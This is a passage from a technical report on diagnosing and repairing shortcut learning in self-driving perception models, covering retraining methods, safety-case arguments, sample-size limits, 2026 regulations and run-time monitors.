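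New frames avoid both problems. The developers would need 4,000 more clear frames without gulls and 4,500 more obstacle frames with them to have gulls in half of each class without any weighting. But just 50 more clear frames without gulls and 300 more obstacle frames with them would be enough for the road cue to determine every label, which would raise worst-group accuracy from 0 to 90 per cent. The gulls' weight, however, would only fall from 5.14 to 4.26. Adding gulls to a frame with a blocked lane would still raise the probability of "clear" from 1 to 48 per cent, so a slightly weaker road cue, perhaps in rain, could bring the old errors back. Developers should therefore check how much adding gulls changes the probability, as well as whether it changes the label.

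Image editing is quicker than filming. The developer can erase the gulls from every frame, or paste gulls into randomly chosen frames of both classes. Erasing could create a new shortcut, because it would alter 4,500 clear frames and only 250 obstacle frames. If the editing left a faint blur, the blur would be as reliable a cue for "clear" as the gulls were. Running every frame through the same editing steps, including those without gulls, reduces this risk.

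Xuan, Piazentin Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, covered the cue with noise instead. Their tool sorts pictures into groups in which Grad-CAM highlights similar features. A person looks at a visual summary of each group and marks it as relying on core or spurious features, and the program extends these marks to similar groups. It then adds random noise $z$ to the highlighted regions $m$ of the pictures in the spurious groups:

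$$x'=x+m\odot z$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Xuan and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pictured mostly on matching backgrounds. Specialists marked six of the 46 groups as spurious. Retraining raised accuracy from 85.7 to 89.6 per cent with their marks alone, and to 90.4 per cent with the extended marks.

How much the network still relied on the background is less clear. When noise covered the birds, accuracy was 82.8 per cent before retraining and 77.9 per cent after, which suggests that the retrained network depended more on the birds. But land birds make up about 78 per cent of the test pictures, so a network that always predicted "land bird" would score about the same. Xuan and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, which would have been more informative.

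### Scenic and the car that looked like three

An older driving example shows why a developer should diagnose a failure before choosing new data. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced a programming language for describing random traffic scenes, which a simulator turns into images. The researchers used it with the video game GTA V to train a car detector on 4,000 images. In one test image, the detector mistook a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three cars.

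To find the cause, they varied one aspect of the scene at a time and generated 150 images for each variation. Precision, the share of reported cars that were real, rose to 80.3 per cent when they changed the car's model and colour. It stayed at 50.5 per cent when they moved the whole scene to other backgrounds, so the background was not the cause. Further variations suggested that the cause was cars being close to the camera.

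They then replaced 400 of the training images, a tenth of the set, and retrained the detector. The test set contained ordinary scenes.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall (share of real cars found) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| New scenes with a car close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| New scenes with a close car at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

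Retraining on copies of the failure made the detector worse, probably because it adapted too closely to one image. The broadest description of the problem worked best, though it lowered recall by about one percentage point. All the images were synthetic, and the fault was a gap in the training data rather than a shortcut, but the procedure would work just as well for a shortcut. If changing the scene's location had raised precision most, the developer would have known to vary the backgrounds.

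### Why a repair can look like a regression

Rebalancing makes the gull classifier worse on the test that its developers have been using all along.

| Test | Before | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back frames from the old roads | 92.5% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Obstacles missed on the old roads | 5% | 10% |
| Accuracy in the town with gulls in 30% of all frames | 50% | 90% |
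| Obstacles missed in that town | 30% | 10% |

The repaired classifier corrects 135 old errors on the 2,000 held-out frames and makes 185 new ones. The new errors occur where the road cue is wrong but the presence or absence of gulls happened to give the right answer. A company that requires each new version to match the last one on a fixed test set would reject this repair.

The repaired classifier does worse on the old roads, where it misses twice as many obstacles as the old version. If the car never left those roads, the developers would have a reason to hesitate, although the old version missed every obstacle under gulls. But if more than about 6 per cent of the car's frames come from places like the new town, the repaired classifier makes fewer errors overall. A better road cue would reduce the missed obstacles in both places. The developers could also lower the threshold for braking,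 but the car would then make more needless stops.

Li and colleagues retrained a network on UrbanCars using labels for both the background and the nearby object. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 91.6 per cent on pictures with the usual mix of backgrounds and objects, but rose from about 28 to 75 per cent on cars with neither their usual background nor their usual object.

Whether accuracy falls depends on the test set. It rose on Waterbirds because half of the test pictures of each kind of bird have the wrong background, so a model that relies on the background makes more mistakes. In Xuan and colleagues' other experiment, a hair-colour classifier had been using mouths, eyes and backgrounds. Accuracy alone would have missed the effect of retraining, because it hardly changed (98.03 to 98.08 per cent) while the classifier's relative sensitivity to noise on core regions rose from 0.07 to 0.37, where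 1 is the maximum.

### Changing the loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is how the gull rule won in the first place. Worst-group training, the method Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

If we count errors instead of using the usual loss, the worst-group error is 100 per cent for the gull rule and 10 per cent for the road cue, so the road cue does better under the new objective.

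This method requires every training frame to be labelled for gulls. A large network can also memorise the rare examples, and then the maximum loss is close to zero, so it no longer corrects the model. Li and colleagues therefore stopped training when worst-group accuracy on separate validation images was highest.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses labels for the conditions of recording instead of labels for the cue. The developer divides the data into environments $e$, such as seasons or cities, and looks for a model whose scores suit all of them. In its practical form, the method minimises

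$$\sum_e\left[L_e(s_\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w\,s_\theta)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the model's score, $L_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a number that scales all the scores. The penalty is zero if slightly rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in any environment.

Suppose the developers have summer drives with the original pattern of gulls and winter drives with gulls in 30 per cent of the frames in each class. The best contribution for a frame with gulls is +2.89 in summer and 0 in winter, so no single value is best in both. The best contribution for the road cue is ±2.20 in both seasons, so a classifier that uses only the road cue has no penalty. Dividing the original data into coast and city would be useless because each environment has to contain both labels, and every coastal frame is clear while every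 city frame shows an obstacle.

A third kind of loss works on the explanation. If $O_i$ is the relevant region of image $i$, the developer can penalise the gradient of the score everywhere else:

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\notin O_i}\left(\frac{\partial s_\theta(x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^{2}$$

With the lane as the relevant region, the gull classifier's penalty is $5.14^2\lambda$, or about $26\lambda$, in every frame. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the total loss is lower when the classifier ignores the gulls than when it relies on them. This method requires someone to outline the relevant region in each image, but not to label the gulls.

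### AutoFocus-IL and the planted icons

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) automates the outlining for planners that learn by imitation. A vision-language model takes frames sampled from a recorded drive, describes the situation and lists the objects that might appear. A detector finds and tracks these objects. The vision-language model then selects the ones that matter for the driver's current action. The program places a soft bright spot on each selected object and adds fainter, wider spots for its positions in the last four frames. The resulting map $g_t$ runs from 0 for irrelevant pixels to 1 for the most relevant ones.

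Their penalty applies to the strength of the network's internal features, $\psi$, instead of the gradient:

$$L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\big\lVert(1-g_t)\odot\psi(o_t)^2\big\rVert_2$$

Strong features outside the selected regions of frame $o_t$ raise the loss. After training, the car doesn't need the map or the vision-language model.

Gong and colleagues tested AutoFocus-IL in CARLA with 200 recorded drives on ten routes. The simulator's driving score, which combines completing the route with driving safely and efficiently, rose from 47.8 to 62.4 on those routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on ten new ones. Six comparison methods used recordings of where people looked, and the best of them scored about two points lower than AutoFocus-IL on each set of routes. That margin is smaller than the standard error of AutoFocus-IL's scores, so the automatic maps seem to have done about as well as human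 gaze.

In a harder version, the researchers added icons along the top of each frame. A red circle represented the brake light, and arrows showed the steering direction, with a thickness that depended on previous throttle use. These icons recreate the problem of the dashboard brake indicator because they show what the car has just done. AutoFocus-IL scored 44.7 on the familiar routes and 26.8 on the new ones, the best of the methods compared. Its score on familiar routes was still almost 18 points lower than without the icons, so the penalty did not remove their effect.

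Part of the benefit came from the spots marking positions in previous frames. Without them, the average score over all four conditions was 28.3 instead of 41.0. The gains levelled off when about three quarters of the training frames had maps, so a developer might save some computing by making maps for only that share. However, the vision-language model judges each object only at the start of a stretch in which the same objects stay visible, so the map may not change if a pedestrian waits on the pavement and then steps into the road.

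### Changing the architecture

The most direct change is to hide the irrelevant part of the image, so that the model receives $m\odot x$, where the mask $m$ is 0 for every pixel to be removed. If the mask covered the sky, gulls overhead could not influence the model, which no penalty on the loss can guarantee.

The guarantee covers only what the mask removes, and generating the mask can introduce errors. A rule that blanked out the upper half of the frame would also remove the traffic lights. A segmentation network could produce a more precise mask, but it may have shortcuts of its own. If it failed to recognise a car on a grass verge, the mask would remove the car from the driving model's input.

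A softer approach keeps the whole image but separates objects from their surroundings inside the network. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *CROCODILE*, added a training stage for the part of a driving model that extracts visual features. Their program cuts the largest object out of an image and runs the network on the cut-out alone. It then compares the resulting features $V$ with those from the full image, at the object's position ($V^+$) and slightly to one side of it ($V^-$):

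$$L=2+\cos(V^-,V)-\cos(V^+,V)$$

The loss is small when the object's features look the same with and without its surroundings and differ from those of the neighbouring area. Zhang and colleagues chose the largest object because it is usually the closest, but this is a rough guide, since a parked lorry can take up far more of the image than a child about to cross.

### CausalVAD

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, modified the end-to-end planner VAD with a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

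$$P(Y\mid do(S=s))=\sum_z P(Y\mid S=s,\,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

$S$ is the planner's view of the scene, $Y$ is its decision, and $Z$ is a context that affects both. The formula averages over contexts, weighting each by its overall frequency rather than its frequency when $s$ is present.

For the gull data, the obvious context is the place. Among frames with gulls, 4,500 of 4,750 are clear, or 94.7 per cent. But every frame from the coast is clear and none from the city is, with or without gulls. The adjusted probability is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 per cent in both cases, so the gulls' apparent effect disappears. However, the calculation also gives 50 per cent for a lane that looks clear, because the place alone determines the label in these data. Adjustment can separate good cues from bad ones only if both labels occur in each context, the same condition as for the environments above.

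A real planner has no ready list of contexts. Tang and colleagues ran a trained VAD over the whole training set, collected its internal features and grouped them into typical patterns, 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the movements of road users. They then trained a new planner from scratch with added modules. Some correct the planner's classification of objects and map elements. Others estimate the part $C$ of a feature $F$ that the typical patterns predict, and subtract some of it:

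$$F_{\text{clean}}=F-G\odot C$$

The network learns values between 0 and 1 for the gate $G$, so it can keep context that helps. Tang and colleagues describe the method as an approximation of backdoor adjustment, not as proof that the planner has learned true causes. The method assumes that context has an additive effect on a feature, which may not be true.

On nuScenes, the collision rate was 0.11 per cent, compared with 0.44 per cent for a small version of VAD. The planners without cameras showed that open-loop scores are weak evidence, so the tests with false speed readings are more useful. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's.

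| Speed reading | VAD | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| 100 metres per second | 18.31 | 6.01 |

CausalVAD has the smaller error in every row. Relative to normal error, though, it is almost as sensitive as VAD to a speed reading of zero, which increases both models' errors about ninefold. The relative increases differ clearly only at the absurd reading of 100 metres per second. CausalVAD still depends heavily on the car's speed, although some of that dependence is legitimate.

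Tang and colleagues also let the planner drive in Bench2Drive, a set of tests in the CARLA simulator, without training it on CARLA. It passed 19.4 per cent of the tests, compared with 14.2 per cent for the small VAD. This is better evidence than the distance error because the planner's decisions affect the situations it then has to handle, but it still failed most of the tests.

### When one shortcut replaces another

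When one cue stops being useful, a network may start to rely on another. Li and colleagues measured this with UrbanCars. The right-hand columns of the table show how many percentage points accuracy falls when the usual background, the usual object or both are missing.

| Training | Accuracy, usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
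| Worst-group, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Worst-group, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting a model's reliance on either cue alone more than doubled the loss from the other. Methods that need no labels for the cue had the same problem. Several of them train a network briefly and use its mistakes to guess which examples lack the shortcut. After one pass through the data, that network relied mostly on the background. EIIL, one of these methods, therefore reduced the loss from an unusual background to 4.2 points but raised the loss from an unusual object to 24.7. After two passes, the network relied more on the object, and the pattern reversed.

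Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they came from the websites of carton factories. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, and it labelled many other things as cartons. Repainting the training pictures in different artistic styles, a known remedy for reliance on texture, worked as intended but seemed to increase the effect of the watermark. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for the standard network and by 36 points after the repainting. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the difference amounts to three cartons. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

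Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, addresses several cues at once. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds or objects. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and weights the final layers' predictions accordingly. The method needs no label for each picture, but the developer has to know in advance which kinds of cue to alter, so it would not correct for a camera trace that nobody had noticed.

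After any repair, the developer should repeat the tests for every suspected cue, alone and in combination. A suspiciously high score on the old test is also a warning that the network may have switched to another shortcut. Suppose a network can detect the sea horizon, which still appears in 95 per cent of clear frames and 5 per cent of obstacle frames after the developers have made gulls equally common in both classes. The horizon contributes ±2.94 to the log-odds, more than the road cue, so the network would rely on it and score 95 per cent on the old roads. Its score would fall back to 50 per cent wherever the horizon was equally common in both classes.

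### Whether a better map means less reliance

A network can satisfy a penalty on its saliency map and still rely on the cue. If the penalty applies to the gradient of the probability, it can have little effect on a confident network, because that gradient shrinks even when the cue is decisive. A penalty on feature strength can also fail, because a network could make its features for the sky a hundred times weaker and the weights applied to them a hundred times stronger without changing the output. Features at an object's position can also carry information about its surroundings, which is the mixing that CROCODILE tries to prevent.

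Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, provide some evidence on how far this happens, though with robot arms and not cars. They trained a small network to mark the regions relevant to a task, then penalised the difference between the robot model's attention and these marks:

$$L_{\text{map}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left\lVert\frac{a_b}{\sum_i a_{b,i}}-\frac{w_b}{\sum_i w_{b,i}}\right\rVert_2^2$$

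For each image $b$ in a training batch of $B$ images, $a_b$ is the attention on each patch and $w_b$ is that patch's marked relevance. The penalty often conflicted with learning the task. In 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, the program removed the part of the correction that would have made the robot's actions worse.

The penalty raised the overlap between one model's attention and the regions marked by a person from 0.17 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. With irrelevant objects on the table, the overlap was still 0.92. Success with these distractors rose from 41 to 71 per cent, averaged over eight simulated tasks, so the penalty changed the robot's behaviour as well as the map. But the same model succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts without distractors, 17 points more, although the map was almost perfect in both conditions. Some distractors may have physically been in the way, but an attention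 map isn't proof that they had no influence on the model.

Zhang and colleagues judged CROCODILE largely by the share of attention that fell on objects, and by how convincing five licensed drivers found the heat maps. Neither measure shows whether changing the background would change the driving decision. Developers who train a model with any such penalty should test it by changing the cue itself instead of relying on the heat map. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, that would mean showing the brake icon in frames where the car had not braked and recording whether the planner slowed down.

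### Losing useful context

Every remedy here requires deciding which cues are irrelevant, and some of the cues it removes may have been useful. AutoFocus-IL is meant to ignore a pedestrian on the pavement, on the grounds that only people in the road should affect the car, but a careful driver pays attention to that pedestrian, especially a child with a ball. Tang and colleagues give the example of a planner that slows at junctions because other cars usually brake there in the training data. Slowing is a needless delay at an empty junction with a clear view, but it is right when a hedge hides the side road, even if no other car is in sight.

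Tang and colleagues reply that the gate $G$ can preserve useful context, whereas randomly withholding the speed input during training discards good information along with bad. Their planner also became slightly better at detecting objects and mapping the road, so the subtraction did not damage its perception in general. But these gains don't show whether the planner still drives as cautiously as before. The gate learns from the same recordings as the rest of the planner, and if a habit helped in nearly all of them, training provides no way to tell whether it was a precaution or a shortcut.

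The developer can test for this with pairs of scenes in a simulator. One pair might show a kerb with and without a parked van, and another a junction with and without a hedge blocking the view. If the old planner slowed for the van and the retrained one passes it at full speed, retraining has removed a precaution. The developer would then have to mark parked vehicles as relevant and train again.

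## What diagnosis and repair contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. For a self-driving car, it starts from a claim about the whole car, such as a limit on how often it may hit stopped vehicles. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, calculations or records. The stated conditions are the car's operational design domain. If that domain is city streets in daylight and dry weather, the safety case does not cover snow or motorways.

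Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, work through such an argument for a camera-based detector that has to notice a stopped car ahead. They assume that the car travels at 40 km/h, takes ten images a second and meets a stopped car every 500 metres. Their crash rate per image is

$$\gamma_A=\gamma_{cr}\cdot\gamma_B\cdot\gamma_{SCA}=1\times 0.232\times 0.0022\approx 5.1\times 10^{-4}$$

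Here $\gamma_B$ is the estimated rate of hazardous misses, $\gamma_{SCA}$ is the rate of stopped cars per image, and $\gamma_{cr}$ is the probability that a miss ends in a crash, which Salvi and colleagues cautiously set to 1. At that speed the car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, so the formula gives about 18 crashes an hour. That rate is unacceptable, though they leave the acceptable limit to a safety expert. The calculation is still useful because an assessor can see which number has to improve. Both a shortcut and its repair would affect $\gamma_B$.

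### Standards and rules in late 2026

Three standards matter most for perception. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. The gull classifier is a clear example, since its camera, computer and code all work as designed. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) divides the causes that ISO 21448 covers into unfamiliar conditions outside the car and weaknesses inside the model, such as inadequate training data. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies safety engineering to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including its training and test data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address.

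The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules exist in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that the United States, China and others may turn into national law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both versions require a manufacturer to show, with a documented safety case, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited safety management, record safety-relevant data and monitor their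 cars after launch.

These rules contain few fixed tests. Presenting the drafts in March 2026, Japan's representative said they relied more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A manufacturer therefore has considerable freedom in choosing its evidence, and the authority has to judge its quality. Judging the evidence is harder for end-to-end systems. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed reviewing how the rules should treat these systems in October 2026, citing limited insight into their decisions and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident.

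The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. In July its road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case among the possible chapters of the updated guidance. The comment period runs until July 2027. The government also plans eight rulemakings to adapt existing vehicle standards to automated driving, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

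NHTSA can still act on particular failures. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which the agency told developers that driverless cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", a term close to the language of ISO 21448. Such a failure can have many causes. If a car doesn't respond to a flare, its model may have been trained on too few examples of flares, or it may detect a closed road only when a police car is parked across it. The developer needs a diagnosis to know which of these to fix.

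### From "shortcut found" to "hazard closed"

Suppose the developers of the invented gull classifier write in their safety case that they found a shortcut, retrained the model and closed the hazard. The argument has four premises:

1. The developers identified the cue correctly.
2. Retraining removed the model's reliance on it.
3. The model did not acquire a new shortcut.
4. The test conditions cover the roads where the car will drive.

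To establish the first premise, the developers need more than a saliency map. They have to test the model on edited frames in which only the gulls change, and on control edits. The tests have to use the version of the model that is in the car, because a result from an earlier version, or from a simplified copy built for analysis, may not carry over.

To show that the retrained model no longer relies on the gulls, developers have to repeat the same edits on frames that were not used in the repair. They should report how much each edit changes the probability as well as whether it changes the label, because a partial repair can correct the labels while the gulls still have most of their influence on the output.

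The developers can repeat the edits for other suspected cues, add noise outside the lane and test the model on frames from new towns, but no finite set of tests can exclude every new shortcut. In the safety case, they can therefore claim only that a stated set of searches found no shortcut above a stated size.

To show that testing covers the road, a safety case needs a description of the operating conditions, an estimate of how often each occurs, and test results for each one that matters. The description has to include conditions that sound irrelevant, such as birds overhead. Driving logs can supply the frequencies. Suppose a model does worse when gulls are overhead, and 5 per cent of obstacles in the city have gulls overhead, compared with 30 per cent in a new town. The average failure rate from the city would then understate the risk in the town.

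Doubts about the premises add up. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the four, the probability that all are true could be as low as 80 per cent.

Even if all four premises are true, the car could still hit something in the lane, because gulls were only one cause of that hazard. After rebalancing, the gull classifier no longer uses the birds, but it misses 10 per cent of obstacles because its road cue is wrong that often. The repair alone supports only the claim that gulls no longer add to the misses, so the argument also needs the premise that the remaining rate of misses is acceptable.

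A diagnosis can also weaken an existing safety case, and one well-confirmed shortcut is enough to do so. The gull classifier's 92.5 per cent accuracy on held-back frames looked like evidence of competence. Once the developers know that the score came from the gulls, they have to withdraw it as evidence for any place where gulls and clear roads are not paired in the same way.

### How much 250 frames can prove

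The gull data contain only 250 frames with both gulls and an obstacle. Suppose a much better classifier made no errors on 250 such frames. If its true error rate were $p$ and the frames were independent, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ frames would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

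| Independent frames, no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The classifier could thus score perfectly on 250 frames and still miss one obstacle in 84. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 frames with no misses, or about 4,700 with one. Gulls appear in 5 per cent of the obstacle frames, so the developers would have to record about 60,000 obstacle frames to get 3,000 with gulls.

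Their position is worse than the table suggests, because they need the same rare frames for the repair, and a frame used for training can't also be used for testing. If they hold back a random fifth of the data, about 50 of the 250 frames remain for testing, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to 5.8 per cent. If they hold back all 250, the network has no examples of obstacles under gulls to learn from. These calculations hardly matter for the rebalanced classifier described earlier, because it would miss about 25 obstacles in 250, which puts its upper limit near 14 per cent.

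Consecutive video frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, a car that approaches a stalled van for two and a half seconds records 25 images of the same van, in the same light and under the same birds. If the model recognises the van in the first image, it will probably recognise it in the rest. For $n$ frames in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the results within a group, the approximate number of independent frames is

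$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the 250 frames came from ten such approaches and $\rho$ were 0.8, they would provide about as much information as 12 independent frames, and the upper limit would be about 21 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent. A safety case should therefore count separate encounters, preferably on different days and streets. Splitting the frames of one drive between training and testing is a related problem because it puts near-copies of training images in the test set.

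The same dependence affects how likely a miss is to cause a crash. In the system that Salvi and colleagues describe, the tracking software stops following a car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a collision. If the detector missed 23 per cent of images at random, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be roughly one in a billion. If it instead missed 23 per cent of cars in every image, the probability would be 23 per cent. A shortcut tends to produce the second pattern, because the gulls or the horizon usually stay in view for the whole approach. An error rate measured on single photographs does not show which pattern is occurring.

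Edited images can supplement scarce real data. The developers could paste gulls into obstacle frames from new drives and test the classifier on them, which is far easier than waiting to record real gulls. If it made no errors on 3,000 independent edited frames, they could claim an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the error rate for gulls as the editor draws them. They would then need to show that the model treats drawn gulls like real ones, for example by comparing its outputs on the few real gull frames with its outputs on edited copies of similar scenes.

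### Defences that do not depend on finding the shortcut

A second sensor can protect a car against a shortcut that nobody has found, provided the sensor does not respond to the same cue. Suppose the car with the original gull classifier also has a radar that reports correctly in 95 per cent of frames whether the lane is blocked, and that the radar's mistakes are unrelated to the gulls and the road cue. If the radar can trigger braking by itself, the car misses only 5 per cent of obstacles under gulls, although the camera classifier misses all of them. The car also stops needlessly in 5 per cent of the clear frames with gulls, where it would have driven on with the classifier alone.

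The benefit depends on how the developers connect the radar. If they instead feed its report into the classifier as a third cue and retrain on the same unbalanced frames, the radar contributes ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.94 to the score. When the radar detects an obstacle under gulls but the road cue wrongly indicates a clear lane, the score is 2.89 + 2.20 − 2.94 = +2.15, and the car drives on. The combined classifier brakes for an obstacle under gulls only if both the radar and the road cue are right, so it misses 14.5 per cent of these obstacles, nearly three times as many as the car with a separate radar. Adding a sensor to a learned system gives the model more information, but a spurious cue can still help outweigh it.

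Rule-based braking is another form of protection. A simple rule brakes when the gap $d$ to an object in the lane is no longer than the distance the car needs to stop:

$$d\le v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At a speed $v$ of 50 km/h, with a delay $t$ of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration $a$ of 6 metres per second squared, the rule brakes when the gap is about 20 metres. Nothing in the rule comes from training data, so an assessor can check it line by line. Such a backup stopped Motional's test car for cyclists whom its experimental planner ignored. But the rule needs a measured gap, and if that measurement comes from the same camera model the planner uses, a shortcut that makes the planner miss an obstacle also makes the backup miss it. A working backup can also hide the planner's fault from anyone who looks only at how the car drives, so the developer should record every time the backup intervenes.

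### Monitors that run while the car drives

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the model during driving and warns the car or its driver when the output may be unreliable. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues built ThirdEye, which monitored a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator. It used SmoothGrad to make a saliency map for each camera image and reduced each map to a single number. In one version, the number was the average change from the previous map. In another, it was the error made by a second network, trained on maps from normal driving, when reconstructing the map. ThirdEye issued a warning when the number rose above the range seen in normal driving.

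The simulated car left the road 349 times in the test, either in bad weather or because the researchers had deliberately trained the network badly. The two best versions of ThirdEye warned of 96 and 99 per cent of these failures, up to three seconds ahead. An older monitor that used only the camera images caught 86 per cent. However, only about 44 per cent of ThirdEye's warnings were correct. That might be tolerable if a warning only slowed the car, but a human driver who receives more false warnings than real ones may soon ignore them.

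ThirdEye compares the current map with maps from normal driving, so it is poor at detecting established shortcuts. If a network had always relied on gulls, the maps from its normal drives would show bright gulls throughout. When an obstacle appeared under the birds, the map would look ordinary, and ThirdEye would probably raise no alarm. It is better suited to detecting when the network responds to something it doesn't usually respond to.

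The monitor that Salvi and colleagues proposed in 2025 uses readable rules about the surroundings. A learning program groups images by weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and similar properties, then gives each group a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a scene can belong partly to a group. On images from the BDD100K driving dataset, the program found ten groups and marked two as unreliable. One consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The researchers then listed both groups as exclusions in the operating conditions, following the format of another standard, ISO 34503. A developer who can't yet fix a weakness can use such exclusions to keep the car out of the conditions that expose it.

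It did less well as a live safety monitor. The table shows the results for hazardous misses of a stopped car, as a share of the test images.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses remaining | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor is better at increasing safety while keeping the system available. For hazardous misses, its only advantage was that it rarely interfered. Salvi and colleagues argue that little danger was left to remove because the tests already excluded the two bad groups. However, the neural network caught most of the misses, though it interrupted the car almost constantly. The fuzzy monitor's rules also depend on which properties someone chose to record. Without an entry for birds, it could not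 have produced a rule about gulls.

### When the explanation changes

Some driving models write a short reason before they plan a path, such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether changes in this text could serve as a warning. Both work at NVIDIA, which makes the model they studied, Alpamayo R1. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with images degraded in eight ways: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, darkness and glare. For each degraded run, they recorded whether the wording had changed and how far the planned path had moved from the one planned from clean images.

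The wording changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. In those cases the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the wording stayed the same. These distances are less alarming than they sound. The formula in the paper measures the difference between two whole paths of 64 points:

$$\lVert \hat T_{\text{clean}}-\hat T_{\text{degraded}}\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} d_t^{\,2}}$$

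where $d_t$ is the distance between the two paths at point $t$. If the researchers applied it as written, 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical distance of 21.8/8, or about 2.7 metres, at each point. That is still most of a lane's width.

A changed path is also not necessarily an error. Under the heaviest noise, the average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, so many of the altered paths were about as close to the human one as the originals. Some changes may have been sensible reactions to poor visibility, although Priyadershi and Frtunikj doubt that caution explains the large shifts.

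A change in the model's wording caught 65 per cent of shifts of more than 5 metres and gave false alarms in 10 per cent of harmless cases. Under the heaviest noise, the false-alarm rate rose to 27 per cent. The method can't yet run in a car, because it compares the model's text with what it wrote for a clean image of the same moment, and a car in fog has no such image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next instead. That check would also miss a stable shortcut, since a model that always relied on the wrong cue could keep giving the same reason. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that the model wrote "the lane ahead is clear" with the same confidence whether the image was clean or badly degraded.

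### Whether explanations should count as evidence

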